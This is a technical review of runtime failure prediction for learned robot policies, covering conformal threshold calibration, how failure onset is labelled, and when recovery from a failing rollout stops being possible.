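# Detection delay and false alarms in runtime failure prediction for robot policies

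## Robot policies, runtime monitors and the false-alarm level

Runtime failure prediction means monitoring a robot while it works and raising an alarm when the current attempt looks likely to fail. The robot runs on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's own state (joint angles, gripper opening) and often a written instruction into actions. Most of these policies learn to imitate movements recorded while people steered a robot through a task many times. They work well on familiar tasks but less reliably on others. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for large instruction-following policies, reported that these policies succeeded on 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks seen in training and 30 to 60% at unseen ones.

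A robot that fails half its attempts needs a monitor that raises an alarm while a person or a backup routine can still help. This is hard because requiring fewer false alarms usually delays the true ones, and an alarm raised after the robot has dropped a glass is of little use.

### How a policy acts and what a monitor computes

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that follows written instructions and is built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. At each call, VLAs and many smaller single-task policies output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy computes a new chunk from new images. Each call is one policy step.

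Chunk lengths vary widely. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, predicted 50 actions per call and its variant π0-FAST predicted 10; both executed 5 before the next call. OpenVLA, an open-source model, outputs and executes one action at a time. A monitor that reads the policy's inputs and outputs naturally measures time in policy steps, because it receives nothing new between them. Chunks also overlap, because 45 of the 50 actions that π0 plans in one call cover moments that the next call plans again. Many policies also draw their chunk at random from a learned distribution, so the same image can lead to a reach from the left one time and from the right another.

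A rollout is one attempt at a task, which ends when the robot succeeds or reaches the time limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), counts a rollout as failed if the robot has not completed the task by the limit. With this rule, no one has to mark the moment a rollout went wrong, but the failure label doesn't record when that happened.

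At each policy step, the monitor computes a failure score, a single number that is higher when failure seems more likely, and compares it with a threshold. The alarm time is the first step at which the score crosses the threshold. The robot's response, called the fallback, is to stop, retry, or hand control to a person. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the score and the threshold as separate stages, so any scoring method can be combined with any method of setting the threshold.

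Some scores measure how unfamiliar the observations are. Xu and colleagues fit a model to observations from successful runs and give high scores to observations that are improbable under it. Other scores measure inconsistency in the actions. Agia measures how much the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks disagree, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measure how widely a batch of chunks sampled for the same moment scatters. *SAFE* trains a probe, a small network that takes the VLA's internal features as input, to distinguish successful from failed rollouts. A vision-language model can also be given the video so far and asked whether the robot is still making progress. This is slow (GPT-4o took 14 seconds per answer on average in Agia's tests), but it catches a robot that is steadily doing the wrong thing.

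Each finished rollout has one of four outcomes. If the rollout failed, an alarm is a true alarm and no alarm is a miss. If it succeeded, an alarm is a false alarm and no alarm is a correct silence. In Agia's test with a mobile robot pushing a chair into place, the action-consistency score gave 8 true alarms and 2 misses in 10 failed rollouts, and 1 false alarm and 9 correct silences in 10 successful ones. The detection rate, the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, was therefore 80%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, was 10%.

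These counts are of rollouts, not steps. A successful rollout counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at even one step. When the threshold is constant, this depends only on the rollout's highest score, and the usual calibration method starts from this fact.

### Setting the threshold

Failure scores have no common scale. *SAFE* alone has two versions, one with a score that stays between 0 and 1 and another with a score that accumulates and can grow almost as large as the number of steps. Each score therefore needs its own threshold. Conformal calibration sets it from the scores of held-out rollouts so that the false-alarm rate stays at or below a chosen target, α, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

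1. Run the policy until it has produced n successful rollouts that played no part in training the score.
2. For each of them, keep only the highest failure score.
3. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Use as the threshold the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

This works because, when a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its maximum and the n old ones are in random order. Ignoring ties, the new maximum is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It lies above the threshold only if it has one of the top n + 1 − k ranks. The chance of that is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which the choice of k keeps at or below α.

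This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the rollouts would not change their joint distribution. Successive steps of one rollout are not exchangeable, since each depends on the last. But as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out, if a single number summarizes each rollout, only the rollouts have to be exchangeable.

With n = 50 and α = 0.1, the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 maxima. A new successful rollout exceeds it with probability 5/51, or 9.8%. Using n instead of n + 1 would give the 45th smallest and a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%, which is above the 10% target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected quantile like this, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

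The correction matters more when rollouts are few, and below a certain number no finite threshold can guarantee the target false-alarm level α. Ten successful rollouts provide only ranks 1 to 10, so 11 × (1 − α) must not exceed 10, and α must be at least 1/11, about 9.1%. A 5% target would require the 11th-ranked score, which doesn't exist. Only an infinite threshold is then guaranteed to meet the target, and it never raises an alarm. In general, a target of α requires at least 1/α − 1 successful rollouts, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

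Not all published studies meet this minimum. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) has exactly enough data, with 19 successful rollouts per task at α = 0.05, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. Agia calibrated the chair task at the 95% level on 10 rollouts, which is too few. Römer and colleagues also used 10 rollouts for each real-robot task and averaged their results over ten levels from 90% to 99%, but 10 rollouts are enough for the guarantee only at the 90% level. These thresholds may still work well in practice, but using the largest of ten maxima as the threshold guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 9.1%, whatever level was chosen.

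The numbers are this small because collecting rollouts takes a lot of robot time. The computation itself is fast. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that maximum-score calibration takes 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Some researchers have therefore reused data they already had. Agia tried calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, but false alarms rose significantly because the policy's behaviour drifts away from what the demonstrators did. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts to train one of their scores and to calibrate it, and they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate sets. Successful rollouts also need to be checked before they are used for calibration. Agia removed by hand those in which the robot succeeded but behaved unacceptably, for example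 with jitter, since leaving them in would teach the monitor to treat that behaviour as normal.

Many monitors instead use a threshold that varies over the episode. *Foresight* (2026), for example, sets the threshold at each step to the average score of successful rollouts at that step plus a margin, which is calibrated from each rollout's largest excess over the average. Such a threshold allows for scores that normally rise or fall as a task proceeds, and the bound still covers the whole rollout. However, it fits badly when episodes differ greatly in length, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps a constant threshold.

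### What α bounds

The guarantee of a "false-alarm rate of at most 10%" applies only to new successful rollouts from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. For such a rollout, the probability of an alarm at any step is at most 10%.

The maximum-score threshold limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a rollout. Thresholds set separately for each step, from the scores at that step alone, limit only the chance at that step. These chances accumulate over a rollout, so longer episodes need higher thresholds. Römer and colleagues compared the two approaches with false-alarm targets between 1% and 10%. The per-step thresholds raised an alarm in 35% of successful test rollouts, compared with 13% for the maximum-score threshold.

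Even 13% is above the target, probably mainly because most of the test rollouts came from deliberately altered scenes, with blocks of a different size or a rope in an unusual position. The proviso about conditions is the weak part of the guarantee. Xu and colleagues tested it on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They calibrated on ordinary scenes, then started the robot with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula, or with a towel of a new colour. Performance dropped for most of the scores, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful rollout. They reasonably note that many of these successes were slow and jittery and perhaps deserved a flag. Still, the bound on false alarms did not hold in unfamiliar conditions, where policies fail most.

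The same gap appears whenever a monitor for a general-purpose policy is used on a new task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes calibrating on seen tasks and testing on unseen ones as standard practice, because rollouts of the unseen tasks aren't available in advance. The exchangeability assumption, and therefore the bound, then holds only approximately at best.

Even when conditions match, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that one might have collected, as Agia notes, so a particular set can produce a false-alarm rate above the target. For example, the surgical monitor has 19 rollouts and a target of 5%. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 maxima fall below the level that one in ten successful rollouts exceeds, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 13.5%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the robot for a year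 uses the same threshold all year, even if it is a poor one.

The other limit is that the chance that an alarm signals a real failure depends partly on how often the policy fails, so Agia's suggestion that a low false-alarm rate makes any warning a likely failure does not always hold. Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 rollouts. With α = 0.1, a monitor may raise false alarms in 90 of those successes. If it also detects 80 of the 100 failures, more than half of its 170 alarms are false, even though the guarantee on the false-alarm rate still holds.

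The guarantee does not bound missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it for every α. Calibration used only successful rollouts, which do not show how high the score rises during a failure. Lowering α raises the threshold, as *SAFECAST* (2026) explains, and for a given score a higher threshold never reduces the number of misses and may increase it. Bounding misses would require calibrating on failed rollouts. Römer and colleagues deliberately avoid these because provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures is too wide to collect.

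α also does not limit how late an alarm comes. The second step of the calibration keeps the highest score of each rollout but discards when it occurred, so the threshold does not take timing into account. Suppose a robot drops a pot at policy step 12 of a rollout that runs to step 60. An alarm at step 13 and an alarm at step 59 both count as true alarms and contribute equally to the detection rate. A guarantee that also covers timing requires failed rollouts, each with a marked moment from which to measure the delay. That moment can be ambiguous. In this example, the failure might be dated from the drop at step 12, or from step 8 if the grasp was already poor then.

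## When a failure begins

Failure onset is the moment when the mistake or stall that leads to failure becomes apparent. Its exact time depends on the labelling rule that defines "apparent". Researchers use several such rules, and two of them can place the onset of the same failure more than ten seconds apart.

One reason is that a failure can be said to begin at more than one step. Suppose a robot has to carry a mug to a shelf within 60 policy steps. At step 8 its gripper closes on the rim instead of the handle. The mug travels normally until step 35, when it starts to tilt, and it falls at step 40. The robot keeps moving its empty gripper until the time limit. The cause occurs at step 8, or earlier if the policy misjudged the mug's position in the first image. The first visible deviation occurs at step 35, or earlier if the camera showed the bad grip. The failed outcome is recorded at step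 60. An onset label should mark the visible deviation, but labelling rules differ in how far back towards the cause the labeller may place it.

### Four labelling rules

For *SAFE*, people labelled failures from video after all the rollouts had ended without intervention. They marked when they thought the failure happened or someone needed to step in. That time is clear if the robot breaks something or makes a dangerous movement, but unclear if it freezes and might start moving again, or if it keeps missing the same grasp until time runs out. In those unclear cases, the labellers marked when they would have taken over, which was a few seconds into the freeze or after a few failed attempts. If the robot behaved plausibly throughout but was too slow, they marked the end of the rollout.

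*FailureSpot* marks the first clear deviation from the task, such as missing the target object, idling, getting stuck or moving randomly in free space. If the robot recovers and completes the task, the annotators also mark the recovery time. Each step between the deviation and the recovery is labelled as failing, or each step from the first deviation onwards if the rollout fails.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* introduces a monitor called VLA-TuG and dates each failure from the earliest point at which the mistake that caused it is apparent. If there is no single mistake, the onset is when a human operator would take over. If the rollout is merely slow, the onset is the end of the rollout. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash labels the failures. It first processes the whole video of a failed rollout and returns a rough failure time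 and one of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. It then processes a slowed clip around that time and picks a single frame as the onset.

*ProTracer* (2026), a system that diagnoses failures afterwards, defines the onset of a failure as the earliest deviation after which the robot never returns to a course that could complete the task. The annotator only has to judge whether the robot's behaviour still fits some valid way of doing the task. A missed grasp is not an onset if the robot then retries it successfully.

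### The rules applied to hard cases

The table applies these rules to five invented rollouts, each limited to 60 policy steps. The entries follow from the wording of each rule, and a range means that labellers could reasonably differ.

| Rollout | *SAFE* | *FailureSpot* | VLA-TuG | *ProTracer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a grasp at step 10, retries successfully at 16, completes the task | no onset | steps 10 to 15 failing, the rest normal | no onset | no onset |
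| Same start, but drops the object at step 40 and fails | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Hovers without progress from step 20 to the limit | a few seconds after 20 | 20 | when an operator would take over | 20 |
| Turns towards the wrong compartment at step 25, releases the object there at 32 | 25 to 32 | 25 to 32 | 25 to 32 | 25 |
| Grips a mug by the rim at step 8; it tilts at 35 and falls at 40 | 35 to 40 | 35 | 8 if the video shows the bad grip, otherwise 35 | 35 if a rim grip could still have worked, otherwise 8 |

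The rules differ most in the second row. *FailureSpot* records a recovery only if the rollout ends in success, so in a failed rollout an early fumble counts as the onset even if the robot recovered from it. Steps 16 to 39 are then labeled as failing, although the robot worked normally during those 24 steps. At 0.4 seconds per step, the rate in VLA-TuG's largest simulated benchmark, this onset is 12 seconds earlier than under the other three rules. An alarm at step 30 would be 4 seconds early under those three rules and 8 seconds late under *FailureSpot*'s.

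The first two rollouts are also identical up to step 39. Three of the rules treat the missed grasp as harmless in both, but only because the labeller has seen the robot recover from it. That information is not available to any monitor at step 10. An alarm then would count as a false alarm in the successful rollout and as an early true alarm in the failed one, although the monitor raised it on the same evidence in both.

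Recovered deviations can also raise the conformal threshold, which is set from the highest failure score of each successful rollout. If the score correctly rises during each deviation, a policy that often deviates and recovers will produce successful rollouts with high peaks. The threshold then has to be above most of those peaks, so the monitor reacts more slowly when a deviation turns into a failure. *SAFE* notes that successful rollouts may contain subtle signs of failure, but its labellers marked only failed rollouts, so its labels can't show how often this happens.

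If a monitor reacted within half a second of the hovering robot freezing, FailureSpot's rule would score it as late. SAFE's rule would score it as several seconds early, even though the monitor reacted to something already visible and predicted nothing. Whether those seconds matter in practice depends on whether anyone can still rescue the rollout, and onset labels don't record that.

Slow rollouts are an extreme version of the same problem. When the onset is the end of the rollout, no alarm can come after it, so every alarm counts as early. In two of SAFE's comparisons, the human labels jump at the end of the rollout, probably because those policies were on the right track but ran out of time. Such cases are rare in VLA-TuG's data, where time-outs make up 0.2% to 2.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark and policy.

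The start of a failure can also be hard to date because nothing goes physically wrong. In one of VLA-TuG's examples, a robot is told to put the largest bowl in the left compartment of a bowl drainer but drops it in the right-hand compartment. The grip is firm, the movement is smooth and the bowl lands neatly, so only someone who has read the instruction can see the mistake. A labeller can date the failure from the first movement to the right or from the release. An alarm between the two is late if the failure began with the movement and early if it began with the release. Mistakes of this kind are common. In VLA-TuG's largest benchmark, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of the 1,258 failures and chose the wrong destination in another 12%.

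For the badly gripped mug, the labeled start of the failure depends on where the camera is mounted. Under VLA-TuG's rule, the failure starts at the responsible mistake, which points to step 8, but the mistake must also be apparent. A close view of the gripper might show it, while a view from across the table might show nothing unusual until the mug tilts 27 steps later, or about 11 seconds at the same rate.

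### Labels that record only the outcome

Most rollout data have no onset labels, because outcomes are much easier to record. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, the simulator labels the outcome automatically. On a real robot, a person can usually judge the outcome from one look at the table. To find the onset, someone has to watch the whole rollout with the instruction in mind.

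For *FailureSpot*, annotators went frame by frame through 500 rollouts from each of three policies, 50 on each of LIBERO's ten long tasks, to mark when failures began. The policies succeeded in 81.4% (π0), 61.4% (π0-FAST) and 53.8% (OpenVLA) of rollouts, which left 93, 193 and 231 failures to label. To keep the labelling effort realistic, *FailureSpot* trained its detector with exact labels for only 15% of the rollouts from its three training tasks. Those rollouts were the ones an earlier version of the detector was least certain about. Labelling with a model is far cheaper. VLA-TuG puts the cost at about one cent per failed episode and under $50 for all its annotations.

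Without onset labels, the simplest option is to label every step of a failed rollout "failure", as *SAFE* does in training. Many of those steps come before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used GPT-5.2 to mark when failures began in LIBERO rollouts. On average, the onset came 40% of the way through a failed rollout with OpenVLA and 48% with π0.

Successful rollouts begin with almost the same steps, but those steps have the opposite label. If 100 rollouts pass through the same situation and 49 of them later fail, roughly OpenVLA's failure rate in that study, the total cross-entropy (a standard training loss) for a failure score s is −49 log s − 51 log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = 0.49. The detector therefore learns to output 0.49 even before the robot has done anything wrong.

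Whether the early labels count as noise depends on what the detector is meant to predict. The value 0.49 is the failure probability under the policy, so it is correct as a forecast of whether the rollout will fail but a poor indicator of whether the robot has already gone wrong. FailureSpot and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* aim to detect failures that have already begun, and both call the early labels noise. VLA-TuG aims to warn before the onset and deliberately trains on those same early steps as examples of failure.

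Outcome labels probably do more harm than this calculation suggests. Real training sets contain a few hundred rollouts, and no situation recurs exactly, so a network can fit the contradictory labels by memorizing incidental details of the rollouts that happened to fail. The accumulating version of SAFE's score is also trained to match the step number in failed rollouts, so it should climb steadily from the start whether the mistake comes at step 5 or step 50. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that this version raised alarms late in three of four test settings, and attributes the delay to this training target.

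The same paper tested how much uniform labels reduce accuracy by comparing two detectors. One was trained to raise the score at every step of a failed rollout. The other, the paper's own method, requires only that the highest score in a failed rollout exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores be higher on average after their sharpest jump than before it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm, was 19.4 percentage points higher with the paper's method for OpenVLA and 18.6 points higher for π0. Both detectors used only outcome labels, so the gain came from no longer training the score to rise at every step of a failed rollout.

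Adding real onset labels to that method helped much less. When GPT-5.2's labels marked the onset instead of the sharpest jump in the score, balanced accuracy with π0 rose from 89.2% to 92.4% on unseen tasks but fell from 88.5% to 85.3% on seen ones. Balanced accuracy with OpenVLA barely changed.

A few exact labels can work less well than many crude ones. *FailureSpot* trained small networks on exact labels alone, within its 15% budget, and measured how often a failing step scored higher than a normal one. On unseen tasks with π0, the simpler of these networks reached 61.8%, compared with 76.6% for the accumulating version of SAFE's score trained on outcome labels. With OpenVLA, the figures were 38.0%, which is worse than guessing, and 64.7%. The full FailureSpot method first pretrains the detector on automatic signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic actions, and then adds the exact labels.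 The same type of network then reached 90.5% with π0 but only 63.0% with OpenVLA. Exact labels seem to be worthwhile once the detector has learned from data that is easier to collect, but not for every policy.

### How well labellers agree

All of this assumes the onset labels are correct, but there is little evidence on how accurate they are. *SAFE*, *FailureSpot* and VLA-TuG give no figure for how closely two labellers agree on an onset. *WorldGuide* (2026), which trains policies to stay on the successful side of the boundary between success and failure, uses a Qwen vision-language model to timestamp each failure to a tenth of a second. The model is instructed to give its best estimate when the time is mildly ambiguous and never to leave it blank. People then check a random sample of the videos. The resulting labels look equally precise for sudden failures, such as a dropped cup, and gradual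 ones, such as a robot slowly drifting off course.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* comes closest to a direct test. Four people judged the failure onsets GPT-5.2 gave for 76 failed rollouts and agreed with the model in 90.7% of the 304 ratings. However, they saw the model's answer before judging it, and the test allowed small offsets. The ratings therefore show that the times looked reasonable to people, but not what times those people would have picked on their own or how many seconds apart those times would have been.

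Independent labels do exist for a related kind of video. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two passes of annotators mark failures in 914 clips made by world models, which are networks that generate video of what a robot would do. Their agreement on whether a failure occurred was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overlap between the time spans they marked for a failure averaged 61% of the total time the two spans covered. For two four-second spans, that corresponds to a shift of about one second. The overlap fell to 50% for clips longer than 80 seconds. The overlap figures include only failures that both annotators marked at roughly the same time, so they leave out the worst disagreements.

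Sharp physical events are much easier to time. In *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, one annotator marked the times of 24 contacts between objects twice, at least a day apart, and the times differed by 0.052 seconds on average. This measures one person's consistency, so it can't be compared directly with agreement between people. Still, it suggests that reading a time off a video is easy, and that most of the error in an onset label comes from deciding what to look for.

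An error of one second in the onset time is enough to change some published conclusions. VLA-TuG moved every onset later, by one second and by two, and rescored the same alarms on a measure that combines early detection with false alarms. Every method's score rose because more alarms now came before the onset, and methods that tend to fire late gained the most. On unseen tasks in its largest benchmark, VLA-TuG kept its rank among the methods. On the real robot, it led one version of SAFE's detector by 25.8 to 25.1 but trailed it by 26.3 to 26.8 after a one-second shift. With another policy, on LIBERO's ten long tasks, its lead over Agia's action-consistency score shrank from 11.5 points to 2.2 after a two-second shift.

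Small average leads are just as sensitive to errors in the onset labels. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that its alarms came before the onset by an average of 1.9% to 7.8% of the rollout's length, depending on the policy and tasks. That would be between half a second and two seconds if its rollouts ran for 26 seconds, the time limit in VLA-TuG's data for the same ten tasks. If the labels were one second late on average, the smallest of the four leads would become a delay, and two of the others would shrink to a fraction of a second.

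Averaging lead times partly cancels random errors in the onset labels, but it does not remove a consistent bias. SAFE introduces such a bias by waiting a few seconds before labelling a freeze as a failure, which lengthens the measured lead of every monitor tested against those labels. VLA-TuG moved its onsets only later. Moving them earlier would lower every method's score, and is the more relevant test if the labelling model tends to notice mistakes late. On VLA-TuG's real robot, failed grasps began 4.7 seconds in, on average, so a one-second error in the onset is more than a fifth of the time available for a warning.

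## When recovery stops being possible

A person can restart a robot minutes after it freezes, but a glass sliding off a tray may be lost within half a second. An alarm is in time if it comes by the point of no return, the last moment at which a named fallback still succeeds with a stated probability. The lead time is the time from the alarm to that moment, and it is negative if the alarm comes too late.

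### Defining the point of no return

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, define this moment formally and call it the recoverability horizon. Let s_t be the complete state of the robot, the objects and the policy at time t. Let Q(s_t, a) be the probability that fallback a, started in that state, reaches the goal before the time limit. The chance of success with the best available fallback is then

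V(s_t) = max over a of Q(s_t, a),

and the point of no return for a required probability p is the last t at which V(s_t) ≥ p. If V never reaches p, the rollout has no point of no return, and no alarm could have saved it to that standard.

The answer therefore depends on the fallbacks, the goal, the time limit and p. Suppose a robot has 24 seconds to carry a mug to a shelf. The mug starts to slip at 6.0 s, leaves the gripper at 7.2 s and lands on the table. Stopping the arm takes 0.2 s and works only before the slip begins. Tightening the grip takes 0.5 s and works as long as the gripper still holds the mug. Picking the mug up from the table and finishing the task takes 10 s. A person needs 3 s to reach the robot and steady the mug, and another 4 s to put it on the shelf. The table below shows the latest time each fallback can start.

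| Fallback | Plastic mug that must reach the shelf by 24 s | Ceramic mug that must not break |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm | never works | 5.8 s |
| Tighten the grip and carry on | 6.7 s | 6.7 s |
| Pick the mug up again | 14.0 s | never works |
| Call a person | 17.0 s | 4.2 s |

The slip becomes visible at 6.0 s. With all four fallbacks, the point of no return is 17.0 s for the plastic mug, 11 seconds after the slip becomes visible, and 6.7 s for the ceramic mug, 0.7 seconds after. If a person is the only fallback for the ceramic mug, the point of no return is 4.2 s, 1.8 seconds before the slip is visible. A label that marks the onset at 6.0 s is correct in all three cases, even though the time left to recover ranges from 11 seconds to none.

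Adding a fallback never makes the point of no return earlier, because V is the maximum over fallbacks. A measured point of no return therefore depends on which fallbacks were tested, and adding another could make it later. *CheckVLA* (2026), which repairs the planned actions of mobile robots, uses a similar quantity called the irreversibility time, the earliest time after which none of the tested repairs restores success. The paper stresses that recovery may still be physically possible after that time.

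The choice of p can matter as much as the choice of fallback. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) describes a recovery method that guides a policy back towards a situation it knows from training. In deliberately disturbed rollouts on simulated LIBERO tasks, the method succeeded 73.3% of the time when it started immediately, 65.8% after a delay of 10 simulator steps, 60.0% after 20, 61.7% after 30 and 58.3% after 40. If p is 70%, only the immediate start is good enough. If p is 60%, recovery can wait 30 steps, and if p is 50%, it can wait at least 40. These are averages over many rollouts, so although the success rate declines gradually, some rollouts may have become unrecoverable within a few steps while others stayed recoverable throughout.

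V can also fall and rise again within one rollout, for instance when a block rolls out of the arm's reach and later rolls back. An alarm before the point of no return can therefore come when no fallback works, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also consider V at the moment of the alarm.

### The window in which an alarm helps

Many monitors are designed to detect a different moment. Römer and colleagues want to detect situations from which the policy would not complete the task if it continued to the time limit. This target concerns the failure probability under the policy, which is the chance that the rollout fails if the policy continues from the present state. It does not account for what anyone else could do from that state.

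In one of Römer and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot has to push two blocks into boxes of matching colours. If a block falls off the table and misses its box, the policy cannot bring it back, so the researchers end the rollout early. The failure probability under the policy is 1 from the moment of the fall, but a person could put the block back on the table. If the block were made of glass, a person would have to intervene before the fall to keep it intact.

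An alarm is most useful after the policy has become bound to fail but before the point of no return, after which no available fallback works well enough. An earlier alarm may interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded.

The window can also be empty. Suppose the ceramic mug slips because the policy swings the arm too fast, and the policy commits to this swing at 5.2 s. If the gripper can tighten, the window runs from 5.2 s to 6.7 s. If only a person can help, the point of no return is 4.2 s, a full second before the failure is settled, so every useful alarm has to come while the policy may still succeed. If 40% of the rollouts that reach the same state at 4.2 s end with a broken mug, then 60% of the alarms raised in that state are false. A better score cannot remove these false alarms if the outcome depends on random actions that the policy has not yet sampled.

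### Unrecoverable states in control theory

Control engineers have long studied a stricter version of the problem, which is to find the states from which every possible action leads to harm. Suppose an arm moves 3 cm per step towards a glass and can slow down by at most 1 cm per step each time. If it brakes at once, it travels 2 cm, then 1 cm, and stops, so it needs 3 cm in total. From 4 cm away, it stops with 1 cm to spare. From 2 cm away, it hits the glass whatever it does, even though it hasn't touched anything yet and its movement looks normal. In motion planning, such a state is called an inevitable collision state.

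Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding all such states. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in states that count as failures; here it is the distance to the glass. If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, the method solves

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

This V is the smallest margin the robot would meet on the best course open to it, not the probability in RESCUE. A negative V means failure is unavoidable. For the arm at 4 cm, V is 1. At 2 cm the current margin is still positive, at 2, but V is −1 because the arm would travel 1 cm too far even under full braking.

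The set of states with negative V can be built backwards from the failure states by repeatedly adding every state from which all actions lead into the set, until there are none left to add. This set is called the backward reachable set. The remaining states form the viability kernel, which *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes as the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe for all time.

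The moment a robot enters the backward reachable set is the latest point of no return that any fallback could have for that harm. Once inside, the robot cannot leave before the failure happens, so the dips and recoveries that occur with a particular fallback are impossible. Real fallbacks are weaker than the best conceivable course of action, so their point of no return usually comes earlier. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore defines recoverable states for one given backup policy. A state is recoverable if the backup, started there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends in a state from which it can continue safely forever, such as standing still. Without this end condition, a state would count as recoverable even if the failure came one step after the last step checked.

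This kind of reachability covers only avoiding harm, so a robot that stands still until the time limit counts as safe even though it fails its task.

### Learning the unrecoverable set from images

The example of the arm and the glass involves only two numbers, distance and speed. The same problem exists for an open bag of sweets, although nobody can write down comparable equations for it. Once a robot yanks the bag up by its closed end, slowing down or turning the bag won't prevent the sweets from spilling, but for a moment the spill is not yet visible.

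Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, solve the equation for V inside a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal description of the scene, the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. For the bag, they marked the images in which sweets had visibly spilled and used these labels to train a classifier, which provides the margin ℓ. They then learned V by trying out actions in the world model's predictions. They didn't have to label the doomed states that come before a spill, because the calculation finds them.

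In one simulated test, a robot reached for a green block between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one unsafe sequence, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they lay flat. According to the learned V, an alarm based on the fallen blocks would have come 14 steps after the last chance to save them. Even an alarm at step 14 would have been too late, so Nakamura and colleagues switch to the safe backup policy while V is still positive, which also leaves a margin for numerical errors and delays. Over 50 rollouts, the method reduced the share in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%. With a real arm and a bag of sweets, it cut the number of spills by 63.6% for a policy deliberately trained with bad demonstrations, in 15 rollouts with the method and 15 without.

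Some failures remained, so the learned boundary or the backup policy must sometimes have been wrong. Nakamura and colleagues could check the boundary exactly only for a simple simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. In that test, the learned V misclassified 2.4% of states, mostly by labeling safe states as ones where failure was unavoidable. A version that received the car's true position instead of images misclassified 1.9%.

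Gaps in the world model's training data can shift the boundary in either direction. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's model without any right turns, it classified states as doomed if only a right turn could save the car, which put the point of no return too early. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a more dangerous error, in which a world model trained without examples of the robot entering a forbidden region predicted that the robot would jump from that region to a safe place. A V learned from such predictions can rate a state as recoverable when it is not.

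A world model may predict well yet give a recoverable and an unrecoverable scene the same latent state. A monitor that reads only the latent state must then treat the two scenes alike. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions such a monitor must reject as a result. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 20 of 100 safe actions lie in these mixed cells, a monitor that gives one verdict per cell must reject those 20 to block every unsafe action. In a navigation task with a ball and a block, a separate network trained only on safety labels had fewer safe actions in mixed cells than two designs that relied on the world model's own latent state. It also rejected the fewest safe actions at the same calibration level. A failure monitor that rejects safe actions raises alarms while recovery is still possible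 or while nothing is wrong.

What counts as harm can change from one job to the next, as it did with the plastic and ceramic mugs. *AnySafe* (2025) handles this by letting the user supply an image at runtime that shows the situation to avoid. The trained network then computes the unrecoverable states for that image without retraining.

### Restarting fallbacks from saved states

A simulator allows a more direct approach, because it can return to the same moment as often as needed.

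1. Run the policy as usual and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy at the start of each action chunk.
2. Load one of the saved states of a failed rollout and start a fallback from there. Continue until the task succeeds or time runs out.
3. Repeat this with different random seeds. The share of successes estimates Q for that state and fallback.
4. Do the same for the other saved states and fallbacks, and find the last state in which the best fallback reaches p.

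Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated household tasks. They ran 1,562 rollouts, of which 262 failed, and restarted from saved states 128,340 times. They first checked that a restored rollout without added randomness repeated the original. They then added small random errors to the arm's movements so that restarts from the same state could end differently.

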